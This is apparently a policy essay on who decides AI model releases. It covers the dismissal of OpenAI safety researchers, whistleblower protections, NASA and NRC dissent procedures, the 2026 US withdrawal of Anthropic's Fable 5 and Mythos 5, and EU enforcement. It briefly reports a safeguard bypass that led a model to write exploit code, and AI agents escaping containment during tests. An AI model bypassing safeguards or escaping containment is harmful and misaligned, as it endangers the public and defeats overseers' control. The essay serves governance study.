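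OpenAI says the researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in The Indian Express (2026), the company referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, but did not say what the breach was.

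The researchers deny giving confidential information to outsiders and say OpenAI put no reasons in writing. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

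No one disputes that Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, or that Wang opened a message meant for an executive. The disagreement is about whether any of this, or something OpenAI has not disclosed, was the real reason.

On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and several oversight groups, including the board's Safety and Security Committee, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, let its researchers talk openly with outside researchers, and set clear rules on working with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

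Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from public information. The newsletter thezvi, which is critical of OpenAI, accepts that legal, ethical and practical reasons may prevent the company from saying more. Both accounts could be partly true, because a manager may enforce a rule more strictly against someone who has become a nuisance. It would help to know whether OpenAI has kept other employees who used Signal for work.

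The effect on colleagues depends less on the motive. Employees who do not know what the offence was have reason to avoid anything that might resemble it, including ordinary work with outside evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues have told the three that they are now afraid to raise concerns, though this is second-hand evidence from one side.

On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask what the three dismissed employees had shared and why it justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They requested answers by 13 November and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information.

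Their letter also cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the employees had a right to speak and got an answer, but had no way to make anyone fix the monitoring.

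### Who had to prove what?

| | Challenger, 1986 | GPT-4o, 2025 | OpenAI dismissals, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the objection? | O-rings might not seal in the cold | The model's behaviour felt off | New designs could hide models' reasoning, and METR needed more access |
| Who heard it? | Thiokol's managers and middle managers at NASA | The people deciding on the release | Colleagues, an executive and a board member |
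| Who overrode it? | Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA | OpenAI, which named nobody | OpenAI limited METR's access, but says it agrees about monitoring |
| Who had to prove their case? | The engineers | The testers | The researchers, who cannot answer an accusation that nobody has specified |
| What followed? | Seven deaths | A withdrawal within days | A public dispute and questions from Congress |

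When the evidence is unclear, the side with the burden of proof loses. In the first two cases, that burden fell on the people with doubts, who had noticed a problem before they could measure it.

Requiring a company to disprove every worry before releasing a model would not work either. Someone can always imagine a way for a model to cause harm, so the company would release nothing. Mulloy reasonably pointed out that a 53°F rule would also affect later winter launches, but he could have postponed one launch and argued about the rule afterwards.

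### What protects an objector?

Ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law, so they do little for staff who report a danger that is legal. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little protection.

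Newer rules go further. The table compares them with two older American arrangements, one at NASA and one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power plants.

| Arrangement | Can staff speak safely? | Do they get an answer? | Can they stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, to listed people and authorities | Monthly progress updates, at large developers | No |
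| EU whistleblower rules | Yes, about breaches of the AI Act | Feedback, normally within three months | No |
| Proposed US federal law | Yes, to listed people and authorities | No | No |
| NRC differing professional opinions | Yes, on paper | A written decision, with an appeal | No |
| NASA technical authority | Yes | A decision at a higher level | Partly, since NASA's head can overrule it |

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law has two levels of protection. It protects any employee who reports a breach of the law itself. Only "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. An engineer who maintains Tern's test servers might be the first to see such a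 danger but fall outside the definition.

Covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. METR is neither one of these authorities nor part of the company, so talking to it would not normally count as a protected report. The three OpenAI researchers would have a better claim based on what they told their managers. They would still need to show reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger, and a general worry about unreadable models might not be enough.

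Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. If a case got that far, OpenAI would have to tell a court what the breach of trust was. Even an employee who won might gain little. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for unclear remedies and for offering neither compensatory nor punitive damages.

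Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers, send monthly updates on the investigation to the employee who made the report, and tell directors about reports at least every quarter. This is the closest American AI law comes to giving employees a right to an answer, although a developer could apparently comply by writing only "under review" in an update.

In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove it had other good reasons. People can report to the EU AI Office through a confidential online tool. But an employee who reports a reckless internal test may not be reporting a breach, because the AI Act has an exemption for research.

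The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect contractors as well as employees. It would cover reports that a company had failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger", even if the company had broken no other law. Someone who won a case would get their job back, compensation, and twice their lost pay, and no employment contract could remove these rights. Like SB 53, the bill lists who can receive a report, and the list excludes outside safety groups. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed its passage in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

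Companies also have their own reporting channels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected violation of the framework. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff could anonymously report violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer could go to the board. These channels suit an employee who thinks the company has broken its own rules. But a Tern tester who thinks two weeks was too short has no violation to report if the framework didn't specify how long testing should last.

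### Formal dissent at the NRC and NASA

An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who thinks the agency has made a technical mistake can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of people who did not work on the original decision reviews the opinion, and the employee can suggest one of the panel's members. A senior manager then issues a written decision, which the employee can appeal.

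In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that important equipment could survive earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his view in 2014 and again on appeal, and the plant kept running throughout. But the agency published the documents, so outsiders could read both arguments, which they cannot do with the GPT-4o testers' doubts.

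Evidence on whether staff trust internal procedures for raising objections is mixed. In 2016 seven NRC engineers worried about an electrical weakness at nuclear plants petitioned their own agency as private citizens. They may simply have wanted a more public process, but the choice was striking because they could have objected internally. A 2018 study by NRC staff found that some employees who had used the formal procedures believed they had suffered for it. Even a manager who replies courteously to an objection can penalize the employee later with a poor appraisal.

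NASA went further after it lost the shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven in 2003. A piece of foam had hit the wing during launch, and managers did not pursue engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. The accident investigation board found that engineers were again expected to prove the situation was unsafe. It recommended a technical authority, independent of the shuttle programme, to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them.

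Under the system NASA eventually adopted, engineering and safety officials have their own chain of command and do not depend on a project's manager for funding. A manager who wants an exception to a technical requirement needs their agreement. If they refuse, the dispute goes up both chains, as far as NASA's administrator. In such a system, the tester who objects to Tern's release would have a boss whose budget did not depend on the June date.

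The arrangement was tested publicly in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because they feared that more foam would break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not take the matter further, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. This does not show that Griffin was right, but everyone knew that he had accepted the risk against their advice.

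A separate reporting chain does not guarantee that people feel heard. NASA's February 2026 investigation report on the troubled 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule described mistrust and heated arguments over how to bring the crew home.

### The case for a short pause

A short pause would give technical staff much less power than a permanent veto, and would be much less disruptive. An executive who thinks the harm from a dangerous Tern would be 20 times as bad as a month's delay should, by the earlier formula, accept that delay only if the chance of danger is above 4.8%. If a day's delay is a thirtieth as bad as a month's, the cut-off for a one-day pause falls to about 0.17%.

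That assumes one day is enough to find the problem and prevent the harm. If a day has only a one in ten chance of doing so, the cut-off is about 1.6%, which is still a third of the figure for a month. A tester's unexplained unease could easily justify a day when it would not justify a month.

Staff could abuse such a rule by raising one worry after another, so a company might allow one pause per objection and require the objector to give written reasons. The decision owner would have to reply in writing before work resumed. OpenAI could extend its 30-minute rule for severe alerts to written warnings from its own testers.

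## Do experts or politicians decide for governments?

Governments can also overrule a company's judgement that a model is safe. The US government did so in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released two new models. Over the next four weeks, officials made or influenced five decisions about who could use those models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They published so little that it is hard to tell how much they relied on the government's own testers.

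### A warning from Amazon

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

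Researchers at Amazon soon found a narrower way round the safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials on 11 June, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026). It is unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to run the tests. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon's point of contact was the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, whose department does not directly oversee AI testing.

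Accounts of what followed differ. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had imposed controls only after he refused. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing before then about a threat to national security. These accounts are partly compatible, since hours of calls could have ended in a 90-minute deadline, but they conflict on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the problem.

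### Who decided on 12 June?

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for all users.

Lutnick signed the letter, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people the president listens to, including Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently played a smaller part. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reports. Officials from the State,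 Defense and Energy departments do review applications for ordinary export licences.

There is little public evidence of what the government's testers found. According to We Got This Covered, a website summarising Politico's reporting, a senior White House official said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic intelligence, had verified Amazon's findings. Kessler told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISSI. Transformer found that CAISSI seems to have tested the model a few days before its withdrawal, but that the results had little influence on what happened.

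Even if the NSA confirmed that the bypass worked, somebody still had to judge how much it mattered. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of ability.

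Both sides could be right. Anthropic was describing what the bypass had revealed, while the officials were apparently worried about what else lay behind the safeguards. A bypass that is harmless in itself can still make a more serious one more likely, and testers could have tried to estimate by how much. Whether to keep the model available in the meantime depended on how bad an attack would be compared with cutting off hospitals, companies and researchers. Lutnick, who works for an elected president, had a better claim to make that choice than CAISI's scientists. But he never told the public what he thought the risk was or how he had weighed it against the harm of cutting off users.

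### Reasons and appeals

Lutnick's stated reason in the letter was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Freifeld, a Reuters journalist who saw a copy. Anthropic says he gave no specific details and that officials offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The government did not publish the letter, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg obtained it four days later.

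Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies about particular customers in China. Secrecy makes some sense there, since a public letter would warn the customer, but less for a product the public already uses. The department had also never before used a letter this broad.

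The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, whereas his restriction applied to foreign nationals of every country. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable users send prompts and get answers without seeing the code or numerical weights that make up the model. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay finds this unpersuasive because people can also reverse-engineer ordinary compiled software, yet the rules do not treat sharing that software with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

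Anthropic had few places to make such arguments. A company can ask the head of the export bureau to reconsider most of its actions, but here that would have meant asking Kessler to overrule his own boss. Congress has also exempted export controls from the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, although a judge can still hear a claim that an agency violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which was probably the quickest way to get its models back.

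Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick many of the right questions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June. They asked which technical evaluations lay behind the order, who had helped prepare them, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and who would decide on restoring access. They wanted an answer by 26 June. Congress can demand explanations and change the law, so it is a forum in Bovens's sense, but it had no quick way to reverse the order.

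### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a letter that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The organisations on a list attached to the letter no longer needed a licence. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that the department had assessed the risk of the model reaching the wrong people, and that it left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

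The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This order makes some sense, because the government could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public. It also suggests that officials were by then relying more on who the users were than on the strength of the filter. They published no criteria for joining the list.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic reports that CAISSI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If they did think that of the old safeguards, the decision to withdraw the model is hard to reconcile with their view. But only Anthropic has described what the researchers concluded, and it had an obvious interest in a favourable account.

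*White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold) reports that Lutnick announced his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The Indian Express (2026), citing a letter that Reuters had seen, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for future models. The government thus gained some influence over those future models through a private letter to one company.

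In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic U.S. senators asked what notice companies would get before such restrictions, whether they could submit technical evidence, and how they could appeal. They also asked under what authority officials were requesting changes to models, and how officials recorded those requests. The senators accepted that the security concerns might have been real, but complained that nobody could predict when the government would act, which might lead customers to choose Chinese models.

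### OpenAI's request that was not an order

OpenAI had planned a wide release of GPT-5.6 in June, but instead offered the model to about 20 companies on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office had raised concerns.

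OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited access at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the partner companies. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but that complying was the best route to a wider release.

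CAISI seems to have played a larger part this time. It ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. But a White House official said in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release their models.

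By the official's account, the government had made no decision, so there was none for it to justify or for OpenAI to appeal. OpenAI may well have agreed freely, but the government making the request had just taken a rival company's best models off the market. Kessler linked the two in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. A company that cooperates for this reason faces roughly the same restrictions as under a licensing system, but without the written rules and rights of appeal that normally come with one.

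### CAISSI's powers and its difficult year

CAISI can test only what developers agree to show it. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes CAISI's May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which let government evaluators examine models before and after release, sometimes in classified facilities. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards so that the evaluators can see what a model is capable of. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations when it signed the agreements, but it cannot require a developer to hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a launch.

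In April 2026 the administration removed CAISSI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the White House's dislike of Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down part of a web page about the testing agreements without explaining why. In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind that decision.

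Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked CAISI to resume publishing its assessments (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings about how Chinese models manipulate their answers (Khanna, 2026). Some of CAISI's work was still reaching the public, since Khanna quoted a July evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that CAISI had carried out with UK AISI.

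Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has doubled as acting director, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Two former officials revealed to the news agency, on condition of anonymity, that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House as well.

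Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please technology companies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thinks the administration increasingly treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. Toh thinks it therefore neglects risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Others argue that an office closer to the president would be more prominent and perhaps better funded.

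The events of June partly support this second view, because the people who shaped the outcome were those who could reach the president. But CAISSI had already lost its director and its right to publish while it reported only to the Commerce Department, so its distance from the White House had not protected it. The informal arrangement could be worse than either formally moving CAISSI to the White House or clearly separating the two, because no public document shows who may give CAISSI instructions. A scientist there who was told to soften a finding would therefore have trouble proving that the request was improper.

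In late June a House committee worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISSI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The bill would make it harder for a future administration to sideline CAISSI, but officials could still ignore its conclusions. Requiring a public summary of each assessment, with secret details removed, would do more to show when officials had ignored one.

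### What did the president's orders change?

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Anthropic's launch. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three departments 60 days to develop classified tests of models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

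The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only consulted in setting this up. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that the order spread responsibility for testing among several security agencies instead of making CAISI the central tester. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The NSA has more experience than CAISI with classified cyber operations, which is a good reason to involve it, but its specialists will not necessarily know more about testing language models.

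The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, check the assessments before the agencies decide. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes seem compatible with keeping the tests themselves secret, which may be necessary if publishing them would help attackers.

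The White House official who denied giving OpenAI permission said that the order bars mandatory licensing, but the order says only that nothing in the relevant section authorises a licensing requirement, and it leaves departments' existing legal powers intact. Lutnick could therefore impose a licence under export law ten days later without breaching the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that thought the NSA had misclassified its model could not sue under it.

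In autumn 2026, after leading developers signed a voluntary safety pact called the White House Accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, it coordinates the federal government's work on AI and its dealings with companies, consumers and other groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles.

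The announcement made it clearer who speaks for the president on AI, a job Bessent and Cairncross had been arguing over in June. It gave the Force no published power to block a model. The Force's stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, and none of its four named leaders comes from the Commerce Department, so CAISSI has no obvious representative on it.

### Advisers with influence in Britain

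UK AISI cannot stop a release either, but its findings seem to reach more people who can use them. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISSI's staff, contributes to other regulators' work and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISSI. This comparison may be a little unfair to CAISSI, which might have reported faults privately.

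Its leaders are close to power too. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, its electronic intelligence agency, as interim director. The British example suggests that testers can advise a head of government and still publish their work, though they might not be as free to publish something that embarrassed the prime minister.

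In Britain a minister answers to Parliament for what a department does. If the government ignored a warning from UK AISI, members could ask why, and a committee could call the minister to give evidence. Civil servants who appear before a committee normally speak on the minister's behalf, so UK AISI's scientists could explain their tests but would not be expected to criticise the minister's decision. Simon wanted something close to this, with experts supplying facts and an elected politician answering for the choice.

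Parliament can hold British ministers to account only for choices they can make. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5 before the launch, and British hospitals, companies and researchers were using it when Lutnick's letter arrived, according to the MP Al Carns. They lost access because of a decision in Washington. Parliament could not question Lutnick, though it could question a British minister about the country's dependence on American models.

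### The European Commission's new powers

The European Union has the most formal system of the three. The EU AI Office supervises models day to day under the AI Act, but it is part of the European Commission, so its staff prepare cases without the freedom an independent regulator would have to decide them.

A scientific panel of independent experts gives technical advice. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, it can send the Office a "qualified alert", which must include reasons. The Commission may then open an assessment but does not have to. An alert at least creates a record that experts warned the people in charge. NASA's senior officials received no such warning before the Challenger launch.

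Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also impose the fines described earlier. Before fining a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel or change it. Anthropic had none of these protections when it received Lutnick's letter.

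The Commission has started using its powers in response to the incidents of summer 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, convened the scientific panel on 9 October. Following the panel's advice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitored their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* (2026) reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November.

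On 4 December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent questions and was assessing the answers, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission has not yet accused Anthropic or OpenAI of a breach.

The Act exempts research, so whether it covers the incidents is still disputed. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks that arise from development, which supports the Commission's case. The scientific panel can advise on what the agents did and how a careful developer would have contained them, but judges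 will make the final decision on what the exemption means.

Politics still matters in this system too. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and commissioners who open a case against two of them may expect retaliation. They could delay the case for that reason without saying so. The European Parliament can question commissioners and can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, although dismissal would be an extreme response to one delayed investigation.

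The European process is also slow. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and by early December the Commission had got no further than reading the companies' answers. Lutnick acted about a day after Jassy's warning, but his department then took 18 days to reverse a decision that better evidence might have prevented.

| System | Who tests? | Who decides? | Who must give reasons? | Who can reverse the decision? |
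|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | CAISSI and, reportedly, the NSA | The Commerce Secretary | The department tells the company privately and has no clear duty to publish | The Commerce Secretary or the president, and courts on narrow grounds |
| US voluntary testing | The NSA, other security agencies and CAISSI | The NSA's director classifies the model, and the developer decides on release | Nobody has a public duty | The NSA's director can change the classification, and the developer can change its release plans |
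| United Kingdom | UK AISI | Ministers decide government policy, and the developer decides on release | Ministers, to Parliament | Ministers can change the policy, and Parliament can change the law |
| European Union | The EU AI Office or experts it appoints, with advice from the scientific panel | The European Commission | The Commission, in a written decision | The Commission or the EU's courts |

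## What limits the discretion of technical officials?

American, European and British law contain rules with a similar purpose to the politics–administration distinction, though no court enforces it by name. These rules limit how much a legislature can delegate to officials, how far officials can go before a judge intervenes, and how easily a politician can dismiss those officials.

Suppose Congress barred companies from releasing any AI model that poses a "catastrophic risk" and created an agency to enforce the ban. The agency's scientists would have to decide whether that phrase applies to a model called Tern.

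### How much can a legislature hand over?

The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give that power away, but it can let officials work out the details of a law if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a comment in Harvard Law Review, calls the doctrine "remarkably lax". The Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935.

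In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court declined by six votes to three to tighten the doctrine. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect enough money from telecommunications companies to subsidise services for schools, libraries, rural areas and people on low incomes. The group Consumers' Research argued that Congress should have set a cap or a rate. The majority disagreed because Congress had told the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount, meaning no less and no more than the programmes needed, and had described whom they should serve. It added that a numerical limit could be meaningless, since a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would pass the group's test without constraining the agency.

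The Court expects more guidance when Congress delegates more power, so an agency that can affect the whole economy needs clearer instructions than one that defines a type of grain elevator. Congress would therefore be wise to define "catastrophic risk", as California did in SB 53, which refers to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But the phrase would probably survive without a definition, because the Court has accepted vaguer ones, including an instruction to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest". The doctrine would do little to stop Congress from letting the agency's scientists decide how much worse a disaster is than a delay.

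European law started out stricter. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy on scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, objected to its bill. In 1958 the Community's Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, but not discretion wide enough to make policy. The judges reasoned that delegating that much discretion also transfers responsibility.

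The court relaxed the Meroni doctrine in 2014. After the financial crisis, EU legislators had allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency. Britain argued that Meroni ruled out this kind of discretion. The court upheld the power because the authority could act only against cross-border threats to markets or financial stability that national regulators had not dealt with. The authority also had to consult other bodies, and judges could review its actions.

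Recognising a threat to financial stability takes considerable judgement, so an expert agency can now have real discretion if legislators list the conditions for using it. A future European AI agency could probably order Tern off the market under similar conditions. The Meroni doctrine matters less under the present AI Act, because the Commission, which includes the EU AI Office, holds the main powers.

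Britain relies more on Parliament to limit officials' discretion. In 1942 an official requisitioned a factory belonging to Carltona, a food manufacturer. The company complained that the minister had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal held that ministers have too many duties to perform them all in person, so an official's decision counts in law as the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for that decision, and for delegating it if the official was too junior.

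If Parliament gave a minister power to block AI models, the Carltona principle would normally let scientists in the minister's department use that power. But Parliament can require a minister to decide personally. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the Irish republican Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because a junior minister had authorised the detention and the law required the Secretary of State to do it. Such a rule guarantees only that the minister considers the decision, so a minister could comply by spending forty minutes on Tern, as the company's chief executive did.

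### Which questions belong to the courts?

American judges can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is *State Farm* (1983). President Reagan's administration had scrapped a rule that required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, arguing that people would detach the belts. The Supreme Court rejected this explanation because the regulator had not considered requiring airbags alone. Officials must consider the important aspects of a problem and give reasons that fit the evidence, but judges are not supposed to ask whether they would have made the same choice.

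An agency might well lose under this rule if it cleared Tern without mentioning the stray password, or without explaining why two weeks of testing was enough.

The Court was more lenient in another case that month, *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation. Nobody had yet built a permanent store, so the NRC's staff had to estimate what might go wrong. They calculated, for example, that a meteor large enough to damage a store would hit a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years. The Court upheld the assumption, writing that judges must generally be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science".

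In the same opinion, the Court calls the assumption "a policy judgment". The NRC knew the assumption might be wrong but considered the uncertainty too small to affect any individual licence. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, thought the agency should directly confront whether to license reactors at all while the waste problem remained unsolved, rather than hide its answer "behind a table of numbers". The NRC had judged how much evidence was enough, the kind of judgement Rudner described. The Court deferred to that judgement as well as to the agency's judgement about geology.

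This gives agencies a reason to describe their choices as technical. *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies* (2015) cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's argument that agencies have several incentives to "cloak policy judgments in the garb of science". An agency that expected judges to trust its scientists would be tempted to present the threshold for Tern as a scientific finding.

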